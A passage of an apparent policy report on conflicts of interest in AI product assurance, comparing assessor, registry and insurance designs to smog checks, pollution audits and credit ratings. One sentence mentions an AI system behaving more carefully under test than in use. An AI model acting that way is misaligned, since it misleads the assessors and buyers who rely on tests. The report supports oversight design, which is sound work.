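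One firm can also keep the list current. The people who run the test can change the entry the same afternoon, whereas a separate registry has to wait for the assessor to report, and may be left with an entry as puzzling as Alpharun's in STAR. Automatic testing increases this advantage. California lets government fleets fit their cars with devices that report faults continuously, so the state doesn't have to wait two years for the next smog check. An assessor that monitored Docket this way could delist it within hours of a bad update, but it would have to be willing to lose a client.

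### Data that would test the model on AI firms

California has its figures because the state collects every result and rechecks some cars. For each client, an AI assessor could start by publishing the first verdict, whether the client bought a repair and from whom, the retest verdict, and the number of trials in each test. Researchers could then see whether firms that sell repairs fail more products at first and fewer at the retest.

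Pass rates alone wouldn't show whether combining the roles weakens rigor. The California Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Smog Check Executive Summary Report* (2025) covers STAR stations, which meet extra performance standards. Those that also repair cars issued about 90 certificates for every 100 first tests, and those that only test issued about 91. But two stations could have the same rate even if one passed the wrong cars.

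The missing evidence is a recheck by someone other than the assessor. It would test a random sample of listed products within a few months, separating those that passed at once from those that passed after the assessor repaired them. If the true failure rates were 10 and 20 percent, reliably detecting the difference would take about 200 products in each group, and a new certificate program might take years to list that many.

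The Bureau of Automotive Repair also has a measure of rigor that needs no extra tests. Its follow-up pass rate scores a station by whether the cars it certified do better than expected at their next smog check. Cars certified by high-scoring stations also failed roadside tests less often, so the score seems to track rigor. An AI registry could score assessors the same way, provided that clients sometimes changed assessors. If the same firm did every test, its score would depend on its own results.

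Neither measure would detect false alarms, because a product that got an unnecessary repair still works afterwards. To detect them, researchers could adapt a method from California, where state officials send undercover cars with planted defects to stations. Researchers could submit one agent with a known fault and another with a long clean record to several assessors, some of which sell repairs, and compare what each one found and tried to sell.

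## Changing who selects, pays and supervises the assessor

In the hypothetical model, a firm with all three roles passes a faulty product because the client can take its fees elsewhere and outsiders seldom discover the mistake. A regulator could remove both reasons by choosing and paying the assessor itself and having someone else repeat part of the work. The Indian state of Gujarat tried this with pollution auditors in a randomized experiment on 473 factories.

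### The experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to file a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney smoke, and report to the factory and the state regulator. Before the experiment, every factory chose and paid its own auditor. But the regulator recertified auditors every two years and could strike off any that filed a false report, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

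Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these safeguards achieved little. Factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Some auditors presumably did not take all the measurements they reported.

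The researchers randomly picked 233 factories for a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. A central fund, raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
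4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked factories in the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. Those auditors had reported that 93 percent of the factories met the limit on soot and dust from chimneys, with 73 percent in a narrow band just below it. The back-checks found only 19 percent in that band and 59 percent over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings were false passes.

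The new system cut false passes by about 80 percent but did not end them. Auditors still placed 39 percent of the soot readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks. The improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones, because the 15 of 34 audit firms that worked under both systems in the second year reported fewer passes when the factory had not hired them.

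About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. For one common measure of water pollution, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per liter, and the legal limit is 30. But nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was just above the limit. Accurate audits therefore gave only the factories likely to be penalized a reason to pollute less. The average effect also depends partly on a few extreme factories in the old system, and capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

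The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that each needs the others. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract work. Some separate evidence supports paying by accuracy, because the pollution that auditors reported jumped when the bonus began. The old system already had a three-year limit on serving one factory, so rotation alone had not stopped the false reports.

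The researchers tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. The regulator's leaders approved a similar system in 2012 and put it into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* confirms that the new guidelines require random assignment. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

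### What carries over to AI

Back-checks would translate best. Suppose a regulator reran one in five of an assessor's tests, using 1,000 trials each time. A recheck that long would catch the faulty Docket about 97 percent of the time, so an assessor that passed it would face a chance of exposure of

0.20 × 0.97 ≈ 0.19.

In the model of the firm with all three roles, a 12 percent chance of exposure was enough to make the firm report that its own unsuccessful repair had failed. If rechecks used only 100 trials, each would catch the fault 58 percent of the time, and the chance of exposure from rechecks alone would be 11.6 percent, just below that threshold. The firm must also lose as much from exposure as the model assumes, which probably requires a supervisor that can stop it from working.

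A low fee can also be a warning, as with a Gujarat audit that cost less than the laboratory work and Delve's $6,000 package. A regulator that set the price of a test could make sure the price covered 1,000 trials.

Other parts of the Gujarat system would be harder to copy. The auditor and the back-checker measured the same pollutant using the same standard method. Two assessors testing Docket with different trial requests could honestly disagree, so a back-check would reveal little about either assessor. Random assignment would need a common test first. Harrow would also have to keep the assessed version of Docket available so that the back-check did not examine a newer one.

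Factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day. An AI system that behaves more carefully under test raises the same problem, and a back-check that resembled the first test would give the same misleading result.

The law also required Gujarat's factories to file audits, although about 30 percent in each group did not. But Harrow can decline a voluntary certificate, or go to a certifier that lets it choose its assessor. Assignment would therefore need a legal requirement, or a buyer or insurer important enough to insist on it. An assessor may also need weeks to learn a complicated system, and a developer may object to a randomly chosen firm seeing its secrets. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about the client is expensive.

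### Why bond issuers still choose their rating agencies

In 2010 the US Congress came close to stopping issuers of structured products, such as collateralized debt obligations, from choosing which agency gave each new product its first credit rating. That May, the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have created a board, with investors in the majority, to choose the agency instead. The issuer would still have paid, and could have bought more ratings from agencies of its choice. House and Senate negotiators replaced the amendment with section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act, which told the SEC to study the idea and then set up an assignment system unless it found a better one.

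The SEC published its study in December 2012 and recommended only a public discussion, which it held the following May. In 2014 it tightened its rules for rating agencies but still let issuers choose their agency.

Opponents had several objections. An agency with guaranteed work has less reason to improve. A board could send more deals to accurate agencies, but it might have to wait years for enough defaults to identify them. Random selection might give a complicated deal to an agency that had never rated one like it. Investors might take an assigned rating as the government's own opinion and stop checking. And an issuer that disliked its assigned rating could buy a more favorable one and advertise that.

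The objection about measuring accuracy is weaker for an AI test than for a bond rating. A bond's next ten years happen only once, but a second assessor can rerun Docket's test in a few days. That would show whether the first assessor reported the result correctly, though not whether the test covered the faults that matter. The objection about expertise is stronger for AI, because few firms can test agents well.

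Duflo and colleagues note that in 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the rating agencies to agree to a more modest reform, upfront payment, which Bolton and colleagues also suggested. Under this arrangement, the issuer still decides who rates its next deal.

In 2011 the European Commission proposed a rotation rule that would make issuers change credit rating agencies every few years. The regulation passed in 2013 kept this rule only for re-securitizations, which are structured products made from other structured products. An agency can rate new ones from the same source for at most four years and then has to take a break, though small agencies are exempt. Few issuers made these products after the financial crisis, and EU law has banned most of them since 2019, so the rule now rarely applies.

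EU law also makes listed companies, banks and insurers change their audit firm after ten years, though countries may allow longer. The new auditor eventually sees the old one's work, which is a kind of delayed back-check. But the company still picks the successor, and an assessor that wants the job can signal that it will be lenient.

### Who checks the assessor

Supervision leaves the choice of assessor alone and tries to make a bad verdict costly. Three kinds of supervisor do this now.

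| Supervisor | Who pays for it | What it looks at | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies | Public companies and brokers, through a compulsory fee | Samples of finished audits | Fine or bar firms and individuals |
| Accreditation body | The assessors it accredits | Procedures, staff skills and some audits in progress | Suspend or withdraw accreditation |
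| Government licensing office | Taxpayers or license fees | Whatever the law specifies | Refuse or revoke permission to work |

The PCAOB, created by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, is the most independent of the three from the firms it checks, because auditors can't leave it or reduce its income. An accreditation body depends on fees from assessors. In the United States several accreditation bodies compete, so an assessor could look for a lenient one, just as Harrow could look for a lenient assessor. The EU allows each country only one national accreditation body and forbids these bodies to compete.

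PCAOB inspectors judged that auditors had too little evidence for their opinion in 46 percent of the audits reviewed in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so these figures don't describe the average audit.

Several studies suggest that inspection makes auditors more rigorous. In 2016 Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies, some of them in countries that kept PCAOB inspectors out. Auditors who could face inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, a difference that had not existed before inspections began. In 2020 Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that share prices reacted more strongly to companies' profit announcements after inspections started, a sign that investors trusted the numbers more. In Gujarat's old system, auditors reported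 more accurately after a recent back-check, which hints at the same effect.

Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman found in 2010 that companies did not move away from audit firms with bad inspection reports. This kind of supervision therefore probably works because firms fear the inspector, not because clients leave.

That fear depends on the firm not knowing which audits the inspectors will pick. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits due for inspection. Its staff then reworked the files. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the SEC's case over this and over cheating on training exams. AI assessors and any future supervisor would recruit from the same small group of experts, so the same thing could easily happen in AI assurance.

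Government examiners also differ in strictness. Many US banks alternate between state and federal examiners on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators*, a 2014 study by Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, found that federal examiners downgraded these banks almost twice as often as state examiners. It found no sign that state examiners were seeking jobs in banking, but they seemed to give more weight to the local economy. A state with many AI companies might be lenient with them for the same reason.

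### Licensed verifiers for frontier AI

Most current AI proposals let the developer choose its assessor and rely on supervision. In the best-known design, the government sets safety goals and licenses competing private firms, called independent verification organizations, to check whether developers meet them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* connects this design to the AI policy writers Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets", and Dean Ball, who favors a version called "private governance" and compares it to bank supervision.

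The main bill in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to Obernolte's announcement. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows it was still in committee in September, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

It creates two outside checks. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would hire an auditor each year to check whether they follow their own safety plans. The auditor would need no license, but neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. Developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI and earned more than $5 billion over three years would also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether those plans are good enough.

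The verifier must report at least every six months, and the government receives each report at the same time as the developer. So a developer could not see a bad report and replace the verifier before anyone else knew. The government must revoke a verifier's license if models the verifier approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This gives the verifier a reason to report faults, which an ordinary issuer-pays fee does not.

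Under the bill, the developer still selects and pays the verifier. Few companies would meet the $10 billion threshold, so a verifier with two such clients could lose half its income if one left. The bill leaves the definition of a conflict of interest to later regulations and doesn't specify whether a verifier may also sell the developer other services. The verifier also reviews some of its own work, because it recommends corrections and then gives an opinion on whether the developer's response is adequate. The government may back-check a verifier's findings by ordering an extra assessment to reproduce them, but the bill doesn't require back-checks for any particular share of assessments.

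The bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The only exception is willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill's defenders have a reasonable argument that open-ended liability discourages people from becoming evaluators, as fathomai reports, and Rumman Chowdhury has called for legal protection. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* suggests another approach, in which professional bodies require assessors to carry liability insurance once insurers offer it. Under the bill, such a policy would have little to cover, at least for catastrophes, so the main penalty for a verifier would be losing its license.

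Fathom, a nonprofit that has written similar model legislation, praises the bill for letting verifiers compete and improve their methods while allowing the government to revoke a license. Competition on methods would be valuable, but verifiers would also compete for the approval of the developers they judge. That kind of competition may have made corporate bond ratings less informative.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft left conflicts of interest to regulation and protected verifiers from lawsuits. It would have covered developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, a much lower threshold for licensed verification than the FRONTIER Act's. It gave verifiers no defense if a model they approved proved unsafe, even if they had warned about the fault, and its verification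 section would have expired after three years. The July bill has replaced the draft on these subjects.

Some states have considered their own versions. According to the Institute for Law & AI's essay, California's SB 813, which would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, failed this session, and a Virginia commission is studying the idea. Connecticut enacted a pilot this spring that lets its consumer protection department approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them, which gives companies a new reason to want a lenient verifier.

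Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, would not require evaluators to be licensed. A supervisor therefore could not punish a lenient evaluator by revoking its license, and the evaluator would mainly risk its reputation. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing and for evaluators inside the labs. These changes would give evaluators more access but would not by themselves change who picks them.

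The UK government wants to start by building a profession of AI assessors. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from September 2025, proposed a code of ethics, a skills framework and an £11 million innovation fund, due to open in spring 2026. It favored certifying or registering individuals as a first step. Partnership on AI recommends that professional bodies also keep public registers of members, investigate complaints and publish the results of disciplinary cases. Buyers could then see whether an assessor had been struck off. But under a code of ethics the client would still pay the assessor, and the AICPA's code did not prevent the problems that the *Journal of Accountancy* described in SOC 2 work.

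*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and co-authors, proposes the most in-depth audits. It describes four levels of assurance, from a limited review to checks strong enough for countries that distrust each other to rely on. To protect independence, it recommends disclosing financial ties and exploring payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. It is still a proposal, but any company could adopt parts of it voluntarily.

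### When an insurer's own money disciplines a verdict

The Institute for Law & AI's essay argues that licensing can't remove the conflict of interest when a developer hires its own verifier. It proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own capital on their judgment of a developer's safety.

For an ordinary product, the argument is strong. If the law made Harrow pay for the harm Docket causes and required it to insure, an insurer might expect claims of $100,000 a year from the faulty Docket and $30,000 from the repaired one. Finding out which version it was insuring could gain it up to $70,000 a year, so it would pay $20,000 for a good test. It would also want to avoid both kinds of error, because a false pass would lead to claims and a false alarm would drive away a profitable customer.

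Insurers face this pressure only if victims can win claims. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* notes that under current US law, an AI developer is generally liable only if it skipped a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. New technology may have few such precautions. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argues for liability because liability increases automatically with risk. The report would let companies divide responsibility by contract, except for harm to outsiders, who never had the chance to negotiate. The shoppers whose addresses Docket leaked are outsiders in this sense.

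CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers can't tell which models their clients use or whether the promised controls exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means to verify clients' security, so insurers could price the risk but not reduce it. Mandatory insurance would therefore need rigorous assessors, though insurers, rather than developers, could hire them.

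The argument weakens as losses get larger. Suppose a frontier model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $50 billion disaster. The expected loss is $50 million a year. If the policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer's expected cost is only

0.001 × $500 million = $500,000.

The insurer would not pay more than $500,000 for a test and repairs that removed the danger entirely, even though they would be worth up to 100 times as much to the public. If it passed 90 percent of the policy to another carrier, its stake would fall to $50,000. The other carrier would have a reason to check, but it would probably rely on the insurer's paperwork. Removing the cap would not solve the problem, because an insurer with $2 billion in capital can't lose more than $2 billion, whatever its policy promises. AIUC, which earns commission and doesn't pay the claims, probably has even less at stake.

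Insurers also learn very little from experience about the risk of rare disasters. The chance that ten developers all go ten years without one is about 90 percent if each has a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, and 37 percent if the yearly risk is 1 in 100. An insurer that had underestimated the risk tenfold could easily have a perfect record after a decade, and it would have won customers from more careful competitors by charging low premiums.

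Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure disasters that private insurers can't cover. Developers above a certain amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run, and independent experts would model the risk. The government could then charge developers for catastrophic risk without waiting for a private market. But Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power, and if that were the only factor, two developers that used the same amount would pay the same fee even if one was far more careful. To reward the more careful developer, the government would have to judge its safeguards, using an assessor that neither developer had chosen.

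A writer who works for AIUC asks on the Institute for Law & AI's blog whether AI insurers will spread good practices or mainly help clients avoid liability. Either could save an insurer money. An insurer that pays for a test of Docket wants an accurate result, but once a shopper sues, it gains by keeping a bad result out of court. Requiring insurers to report failed tests to a regulator would reduce that conflict, but insurers might then order fewer tests.

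## How an AI trust registry can be built to resist its owner's interests

Even if a regulator or an insurer hired the most careful assessor available, buyers would still depend on whoever keeps the registry. The owner could leave up an entry for a product that has since changed, hide a failed test that came before a pass, or reject records from rival assessors. A registry's design can make each of these harder, but every safeguard has drawbacks, and somebody can usually find a way around it.

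### Who runs the list

| Operator | Pressure it removes | What it costs | Who could still bend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | Profit from listings and repairs | Slow to build, and depends on a budget | Politicians protecting a national company |
| Nonprofit | Shareholders | Needs fees or grants | Its biggest fee payers |
| Consortium | Control by a single firm | Slow decisions | Whichever side holds the most seats |
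| Vendor | None | Little, and it can start at once | Its own sales staff |

A registry's source of funding matters more than its legal form. TRUSTe was still a nonprofit when it began skipping annual reviews. In the earlier example, delisting Docket had an expected cost of $42,000 for its registry ($32,000 in lost fees and $10,000 in legal risk), while keeping it cost $5,000. If a fixed levy on all assessors paid for the registry instead, delisting Docket would no longer mean losing fees, but the $10,000 legal risk would still be twice the cost of keeping the entry. If Harrow had also agreed in advance to suspension under fixed rules, and that agreement cut the chance of a lawsuit from 5 percent to 1 percent, the legal risk would fall to $2,000 and the registry would be better off delisting Docket.

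The board could still undo this. Suppose it has nine seats, three each for assessors, listed companies and relying parties. Assessors and listed companies both tend to lose when an entry is removed, so relying parties could lose every delisting vote six to three. Relying parties need at least five seats. Buyers' groups or insurers should fill those seats, because the owner would pick its friendliest customers. Volunteers may be hard to find, since a furniture retailer, for example, gains little from meetings about other companies' software. Insurers have more reason to attend, but they don't always want strict verdicts, as bond ratings showed.

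### The EU database

The EU AI Act creates a public registry for systems it treats as high-risk, such as those that filter job applications. According to the European Commission's *Article 71*, the Commission controls the registry, companies enter the data about their own systems, and most of that data must be public and machine-readable.

The Commission sells neither assessments nor repairs, so it has no commercial reason to hide or favor an entry. But the database will hold much less than a buyer needs. The fields in the European Commission's *Annex VIII* include the system's purpose, whether it is on the market or recalled, and the expiry date of any certificate from a notified body, but not the test date, the payer, a repair or a refused certificate. Most entries will contain no outside assessment because, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, only companies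 whose systems use biometrics need to supply a notified body's certificate. The others supply their own declaration that the system complies.

A company that believes its system falls under an exception must still register it. Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* explains that earlier drafts of this year's amendments would have ended that duty. The final text kept the duty but cut two fields from the registration. These companies now have to name the exception they rely on but not explain why it applies.

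The database is also late. Henning (2026), in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reported in July that the Commission would not open it until the second half of 2027. The duty to register may already have begun. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter, until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, but the duty is in Section 5, so on a literal reading it began on 2 August 2026. A company could answer that it has nothing to register until December 2027, because the definition of a high-risk system is in Section 1.

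Even then the list will have gaps. Systems already on the market when the rules start don't have to comply unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The declarations will also be hard to compare without agreed standards for high-risk systems, and only one such standard had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Docket, which probably isn't high-risk, may never be in the database.

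### What an entry should record

A useful registry entry shows a buyer how strong the evidence is and who earned money from the result. Here is a fictional entry for Docket, whose assessor, Pell Assurance, has a sister company that sells repairs.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | 1182 |
| Product | Docket 3.2, made by Harrow |
| Language model inside | Supplier, name and version, as tested |
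| Criteria | No more than 2 percent of refund decisions wrong; no disclosure of another customer's order |
| Verdict | Pass |
| Evidence | 1,000 trial requests: 14 wrong decisions, no disclosures |
| Scope | Whole product, refund requests in English up to $500 |
| Not tested | Other languages; the shop's own payment software |
| Access | Logs and internal instructions |
| Test dates | 2 to 13 November 2026 |
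| Assessor | Pell Assurance; accreditor and accreditation number |
| Who chose the assessor | Harrow |
| Who paid | Harrow, a flat fee before testing began |
| Repairs since the last test | Filtering system, $60,000, sold by Pell Systems (same owner as the assessor) |
| Other business with the assessor's group | Monitoring, $30,000 a year |
| Earlier assessments | Record 1067, September 2026: fail, same assessor |
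| Rechecks by others | None yet |
| Status | Current until 13 November 2027, or until the language model changes |
| Signatures | Pell Assurance; Harrow for the payment fields |

As with AIUC's tests, a clean result only puts an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit depends on the number of trials. After 1,000 trials without a disclosure, Docket could still leak up to about three orders in every 1,000 decisions.

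A record like this makes short tests, narrow retests and self-review visible. It also requires assessors to make specific statements that can be proved false, where they could otherwise be vague. If Pell writes "none" under repairs and an invoice turns up, an investigator can prove the lie from a single file, without comparing hundreds of verdicts. Pell could get around the field by sending Harrow to an unrelated repairer in return for a commission, so the field must also cover payments from repairers.

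Harrow may not want competitors to know what it paid. Listing price bands instead of exact prices would protect Harrow and still let buyers see that Pell's owner earned far more from the repair than from the test. Pell should file and sign the record itself, because when companies fill in their own entries, as they do in the EU database, a flattering description can go straight to the public.

### A log that includes the failures

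The record above mentions an earlier fail only because somebody chose to include it. An append-only log, like those used in Certificate Transparency, would take away that choice. But those logs have no record of applicants that an authority turned down, and browsers can enforce logging because every website wants its certificate accepted. Nobody needs to present a failed test, so a log of assessments has to capture each one before anyone knows the result:

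1. Before running a single trial, the assessor files an opening entry with the maker, the product, the criteria and the planned number of trials.
2. The log returns a signed receipt with the date.
3. Within 60 days the assessor files a pass, a fail or a withdrawal, and for a withdrawal says who stopped the test.
4. If nothing arrives, the log marks the entry "no result".
5. Every later suspension, appeal or delisting becomes a new entry that refers to the first.
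6. Outsiders keep copies of the log's fingerprints, so they can prove it if the owner rewrites an old entry.

This would expose the equivalent of rating shopping. With the same mix of applicants as before and the 100-request test, about one in ten products that pass on their first attempt breach the criteria. Among unchanged products that fail twice and then pass, about 86 percent breach them, because sound products very rarely fail twice. Both groups would look the same on a list that shows only passes.

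Harrow could still rehearse in private, but that does little harm if the official test uses fresh requests, because a lucky pass in rehearsal doesn't improve the odds of passing the official test. To cheat effectively, Harrow would need the assessor's help, for example by having it run the official test first and open the entry only after a pass. Harrow could also submit the same product under a new name, so the log should let readers search by maker. The owner might refuse to log a rival's records. A rule that it must accept any correctly signed record from an accredited assessor would prevent that, provided someone other than the owner does the accrediting.

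Companies will object to publishing failures, and some of their reasons are good. A detailed failure report could show attackers a flaw that Harrow hasn't fixed or reveal an unannounced product. The log can address both concerns by publishing only the criteria, date and result, and withholding the product's name until it goes on sale.

The objection that companies will avoid a voluntary certificate if failures are public is harder to answer, because some will. But publishing failures also makes longer tests more attractive to companies with sound products. If Docket is sound, it is far less likely to fail by bad luck in 1,000 trials than in 100, so Harrow would have a reason to pay for the longer test. It would have little reason to do so if it could retake the short one in secret.

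Under Article 45 of the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, EU notified bodies must tell a national authority and one another about certificates they refuse, suspend or withdraw, and otherwise keep what they learn confidential. This warns the next assessor without embarrassing the company in public. But buyers don't see these reports, and a company that drops its application before a refusal probably leaves nothing to report. A lenient assessor could even use the refusals to find customers. A government can discipline an assessor that does this, but nobody can in a voluntary market, so the case for a public log is stronger there.

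### Delisting by rule

Expiry is the only kind of delisting that needs no decision. If a fault appears at a random point in a certificate's life and nobody acts, the entry stays up afterwards for an average of half that life. That is two years for the four-year certificates the EU AI Act allows for stand-alone high-risk systems, and six months for AIUC's 12-month certificates. For a 90-day certificate it would be 45 days. Shorter certificates mean more testing, so a registry might combine a full test each year with a smaller one each quarter, much as AIUC does.

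Fixed triggers can deal with most of the rest:

| Trigger | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate expires | Entry moves to the history page the same day | Software |
| Maker changes the language model | Suspension until a retest | Software |
| Maker misses a quarterly test | Suspension after seven days | Software |
| Another assessor's recheck fails | Suspension, then a ruling within 30 days | Panel |
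| Outsider makes a documented complaint | Ruling within 30 days, with reasons | Panel |
| Assessor loses its accreditation | Warning on all its entries, which expire in 90 days | Software |

The panel's members should have no sales duties and earn the same whatever they decide, and the owner should not be able to dismiss them during their term. The owner could still delay passing complaints to the panel. If complaints go into the log when they arrive, everyone can see how long each has waited.

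Harrow could avoid the second trigger by not reporting that it had changed the model. To catch this, the assessor could send Docket a few standard requests every week and compare the answers with earlier ones. Companies could also dispute what counts as a change. The EU act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the company described them in advance. A company therefore has an incentive to describe its future changes broadly.

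The registry also needs a rule for whether an entry stays suspended during an appeal. Suppose a suspension makes 50 shops stop using Docket, and each pays Harrow $2,000 a year. Thirty days of mistaken suspension would cost Harrow about $8,200. If Docket is faulty and stays in use, 20 extra wrong decisions a day at $40 each would cost shops and shoppers $24,000 over the same period. With these figures, suspending first is the better rule if the trigger is right more than about a quarter of the time. Even a few weeks without income could put a small company out of business, so the panel needs a deadline too. If it misses the deadline, the entry could return with a note that the case is still open.

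The EU act requires notified bodies to give reasons for suspending or withdrawing a certificate. It also requires that companies have a way to appeal, but sets no time limit for the appeal. The notified body decides how long the company, its own client, has to correct a fault before losing the certificate.

### Leaving the list

In the earlier example, Harrow stayed with an expensive registry because 45 of its 50 shops checked only that one. If Pell signs the record and gives Harrow a copy, Harrow can take it to any list, and anyone can check the signature without asking the first registry. If every list also uses the same log, a shop can switch lists and still see every product, so Harrow and the shops no longer have to switch together.

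Having several lists could bring back the old problem, because makers would prefer a list that hides failures. The license to copy the log should therefore require every list to show a product's current status and link to its history. Because copying is free, nobody can charge readers much, just as rating agencies couldn't after photocopying spread. This is another reason to fund the log with a levy on assessors. A dominant owner could still defeat portability by persuading large buyers to name its list in their contracts. Buyers can avoid this by asking for a record with certain fields, whichever list it appears on.

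### Two specifications from 2026

HOL's *HCS-25 AI Trust Score* is a draft method from Hashgraph Online for combining many signals about an agent or model into one number. Each input becomes a score *c* from 0 to 100 with a published weight *w*, and the total is

Σ(w × c) / Σw.

The sample record has scores of 99.7 for uptime, 73.1 for marketplace feedback, 92.3 and 85 for checks on the agent's output, and 86 for simple arithmetic. The arithmetic test has a weight of 0.5 and the others a weight of 1, so the total is

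(99.7 + 73.1 + 92.3 + 85 + 0.5 × 86) / 4.5 ≈ 87.4,

which matches the published figure. An owner that secretly raised a client's total would be easy to catch.

Recomputing the total doesn't test the inputs, though. The largest default weight, 6, goes to results from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. If the sample also had an Arena score, that score would make up 57 percent of the total weight. Private testing that raised the Arena score by 10 points would raise the total by 5.7, and anyone who recomputed the total would get the same inflated result.

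HOL marks missing data instead of ignoring it, but it counts some inputs only when they are present. If marketplace feedback were one of these, and the agent left that marketplace, its total would rise from 87.4 to 91.4. Many of the other inputs measure popularity, sales or general ability. One credits models for their number of parameters, which does not show whether Docket leaks addresses.

The other specification, Hood's (2026) *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, takes nearly the opposite approach to calculating scores. It models agent scoring on consumer credit bureaus such as Experian and Equifax. The draft standardizes an agent's identity, the format of its score (from 0 to 1) and the issuer's signature, but leaves the formula to each issuer as a trade secret. Several issuers may score the same agent, and each relying party decides which to accept, which makes it easier to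 leave a bad issuer. Because the formulas are secret, an outsider can check who signed a score but not whether the calculation was fair. Hood recommends, but does not require, that issuers publish a description of their method.

Hood requires software to reject a score that has no timestamp, and recommends a maximum age of 24 hours for simple lookups and 30 seconds for purchases. But the timestamp records when the issuer calculated the score, so an issuer could recalculate every 30 seconds from a year-old test. The draft also acknowledges that the protocol can't stop a compromised issuer from giving any score it likes. An issuer that inflates scores for its clients would be just as hard to stop. The draft suggests comparing several issuers and logging the scores.

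The credit bureau comparison does not address who pays. Bureaus earn much of their money from the lenders who read their reports, while bond issuers pay the agencies that rate them, and the draft would allow either arrangement. Hood works for Nomotic, and agents in the draft's top tier must use the .nomo package format, which is apparently the company's own. The draft is one author's working document, not an adopted internet standard, and it expires on 30 December 2026 unless a new version replaces it.

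| | EU database | HOL's trust score | Hood's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field for the payer | No | No | No |
| Failed assessments | Authorities and notified bodies learn of refusals; the public doesn't | No separate record | Suggests logging scores |
| Date given | Certificate expiry | Time of calculation | Time of calculation |
| What outsiders can check | The certificate, if there is one | The arithmetic | The signature |

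### A minimum set for a small market

A market with three or four capable assessors probably can't support a separate firm for every role. One firm could test, repair and keep the list for now if a large buyer or an insurer insisted on these terms:

1. The firm opens a public log entry before each test and publishes every result.
2. Each record names the payer, the number of trials, and any repair sold by the assessor or a firm tied to it.
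3. Entries expire within a year, and a change of language model suspends them at once.
4. A panel on which relying parties hold the majority rules on complaints and appeals, and the owner can't overrule it.
5. Someone else rechecks a random sample of listed products.
6. A company that fails gets a report detailed enough to take to another repairer or a second assessor.
7. Anyone may copy the signed records.

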